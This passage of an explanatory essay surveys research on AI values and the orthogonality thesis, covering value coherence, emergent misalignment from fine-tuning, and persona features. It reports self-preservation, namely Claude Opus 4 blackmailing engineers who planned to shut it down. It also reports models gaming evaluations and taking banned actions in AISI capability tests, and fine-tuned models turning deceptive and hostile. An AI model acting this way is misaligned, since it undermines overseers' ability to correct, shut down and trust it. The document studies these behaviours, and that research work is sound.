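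They tested ten models, six of them with step-by-step reasoning both on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never moved in the wrong direction. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best:

| GPT-5.4 model | Sequences in order, reasoning off | Sequences in order, reasoning on |
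|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues, that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. But the comparison between small and large models is confounded because companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so Mini might have inherited the larger model's preferences in a more coherent form.

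The test is also strict, since a sequence fails if the model's preference dips even slightly at any step. If each of the six steps independently had an 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of sequences would pass. So the models' choices could usually move in the right direction and still produce an average pass rate of 59.5%. Further tests by Ajayi and colleagues confirmed that they usually do move in the right direction. The models did much better on statements about life and species than on religion or personal freedom, which suggests that they may have learned people's disagreements along with their opinions.

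This result doesn't contradict utility convergence, because two models can be inconsistent in the same way. But it does make the fitted utilities harder to treat as final goals. If a model's ranking of outcomes changes whenever someone rewords them, the model may not have a settled ranking for other models to converge on.

### Shared priorities and remaining differences

Two other studies from 2025 tested models' values more directly. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LitmusValues, a test that presents models with 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI learns that another AI has been faking some of its medical results, but exposing it would stop trials that are helping dying patients. A separate model labelled each option with the values that supported it, such as truthfulness or care. For each model tested, Chiu and colleagues then ranked 16 values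 by how often the model chose the options those values supported, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins.

All the leading models ranked privacy first or second, but their rankings of care varied. Care was among the top three values for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most families, larger and smaller models had similar priorities, but in some, such as Llama 4 and Gemma 3, priorities differed a lot, perhaps because the developers had trained the models differently.

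Asking models about their values gave quite different results from giving them dilemmas. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to say which of two values was more important, their answers put privacy fourteenth, but their choices in the dilemmas put it first. Those choices are closer to behaviour than answers to a questionnaire, but they were still responses to written stories and had no real consequences.

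Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, used everyday requests for advice instead. They collected 104 questions, many from real conversations with chatbots, and generated five answers to each. People rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. If people who cared about tradition tended to identify with a certain answer, that answer could be used to measure how much a respondent values tradition.

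Han and colleagues then had 44 language models rate the answers. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. They attribute this pattern to the later training that turns models into helpful and harmless assistants, whereas Mazeika and colleagues pointed to the text used in initial training. Both causes could contribute, and neither study separates them.

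Larger models in the Han study had sharper profiles, scoring some values well above others, while smaller models scored all values about the same. That needn't conflict with convergence, because two models can both have sharp profiles and favor the same values. Chiu and colleagues' finding that model size usually makes little difference is harder to reconcile with convergence. They ranked broad values, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared specific outcomes, which may partly explain the disagreement.

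These results weaken the idea that capability and values are unrelated in practice, but they give little support to the idea that capability alone produces particular values. A better experiment would train small and large models on two very different collections of text. Suppose the small models trained on different collections made the same choice 60% of the time. If the large ones did so 80% of the time, capability would seem to be making their values more alike. If they did so only 50% of the time, the training text would seem to matter more as models improved. Both collections would probably consist of human writing, though, so the large models might agree only about things that humans agree about.

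### Changing a model's behaviour by training it

We can learn more about causes by changing a model's training than by comparing finished models. One way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

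Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the training used 6,000 examples. Afterwards, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

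One explanation is that models already contain something like a stock of characters learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Nadaf took a model that had not yet been fine-tuned to misbehave and looked for patterns of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When he blocked these patterns throughout training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added them to the original model, the share rose to as much as 45.4%. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the method did not prevent misalignment selectively.

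In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four models, involving sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single pattern could cause as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to become misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

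These experiments give the developmental claim some support. Two copies of a model start with the same knowledge and skills, and training one of them on a few thousand examples can make it far more hostile than the other. But the experiments also count against the picture of an AI as a planner whose goals can be replaced without changing anything else. When the engineers changed how the model wrote code, its opinions about dictators changed too. Some possible combinations of traits may therefore be hard to produce with this kind of training.

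Later work by Nadaf found the opposite of what Betley and colleagues reported. When he fine-tuned his own model on the insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This result comes from one fairly small model, however.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice affected the model again. The apparently lasting change in the model's values had depended partly on the length of the answers.

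Models with almost the same overall misalignment score can also misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* when they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models trained on the same questions with harmless answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the test questions alone were not causing it. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between particular models could be due to chance.

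### Teaching a model not to blackmail people

Training can also make behaviour better. The AI company Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers who planned to shut them down. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later research, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in the same test.

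Opus 4 could surely have explained why blackmail is wrong, much as GPT-4o explained why it wouldn't give people tumours, but knowing the right answer evidently wasn't enough to stop it from resorting to blackmail. We can't be certain that any one cause explains the improvement since then, because later models differ from Opus 4 in many ways.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases very like the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits, so a model can evidently learn to pass a test without changing much elsewhere.

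Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes the blackmail came mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This fits the villains that Vetter and colleagues found, and it could also explain self-preservation without instrumental convergence. A model might resist shutdown because it has worked out that it can't achieve its goals while switched off, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story. Better stories in the training data might fix the second problem but do little about the first.

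### Cheating on tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models tasks such as breaking into simulated computer systems and finding hidden pieces of text. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they used shortcuts or took actions that the rules explicitly banned. CyberScoop reports that more capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and that the researchers blamed training techniques for the cheating.

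With only five models, a weak connection between capability and cheating would be easy to miss. If capability really makes no difference, that would fit the developmental claim fairly well, though the claim is about goals rather than behaviour such as cheating.

### From behaviour to final goals

A model that cheats on a programming test might want a high score for its own sake. It might have picked up a habit of cheating because training rewarded any program that passed the tests. Or it might have misunderstood which shortcuts the rules allowed. All three would produce the same cheating, much as the two factory agents with different beliefs and utilities made the same choices.

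Researchers can sometimes tell these explanations apart by changing the situation. If the model misunderstood the rules, stating them more clearly should help. If it takes the shortcut out of habit, it may keep doing so even where this lowers its score. A model that wanted high scores would drop the shortcut there and look for other ways to raise its score, including ones it never encountered in training. A cheating rate doesn't show which of these is happening or that a model has a stable final goal.

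To show that a trained system has a stable goal, we would need to test whether the goal survives further training. In a report on using AI agents to reduce alignment failures, Anthropic acknowledges that its tests only approximate real misbehaviour, and that it didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks. Bad behaviour needs the same test, because if a few dozen examples can remove a tendency, it is much less stable than the paperclip maximizer's goal.

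The measurements have even less bearing on the weak form of the thesis. If all language models came to share the same values because they learned from similar text, an equally intelligent paperclip maximizer of some other design could still be possible.

Researchers might eventually be able to use trained models to test the strong form. They could give copies of one model different final goals, reward other copies in some unrelated way for pursuing the same goals, and compare how well the two groups planned. They would first need a reliable way to give a model a final goal and to check that the model had adopted it. Current fine-tuning methods can make a model more hostile or more scrupulous, but nobody has shown that they can give it the final goal of making paperclips.
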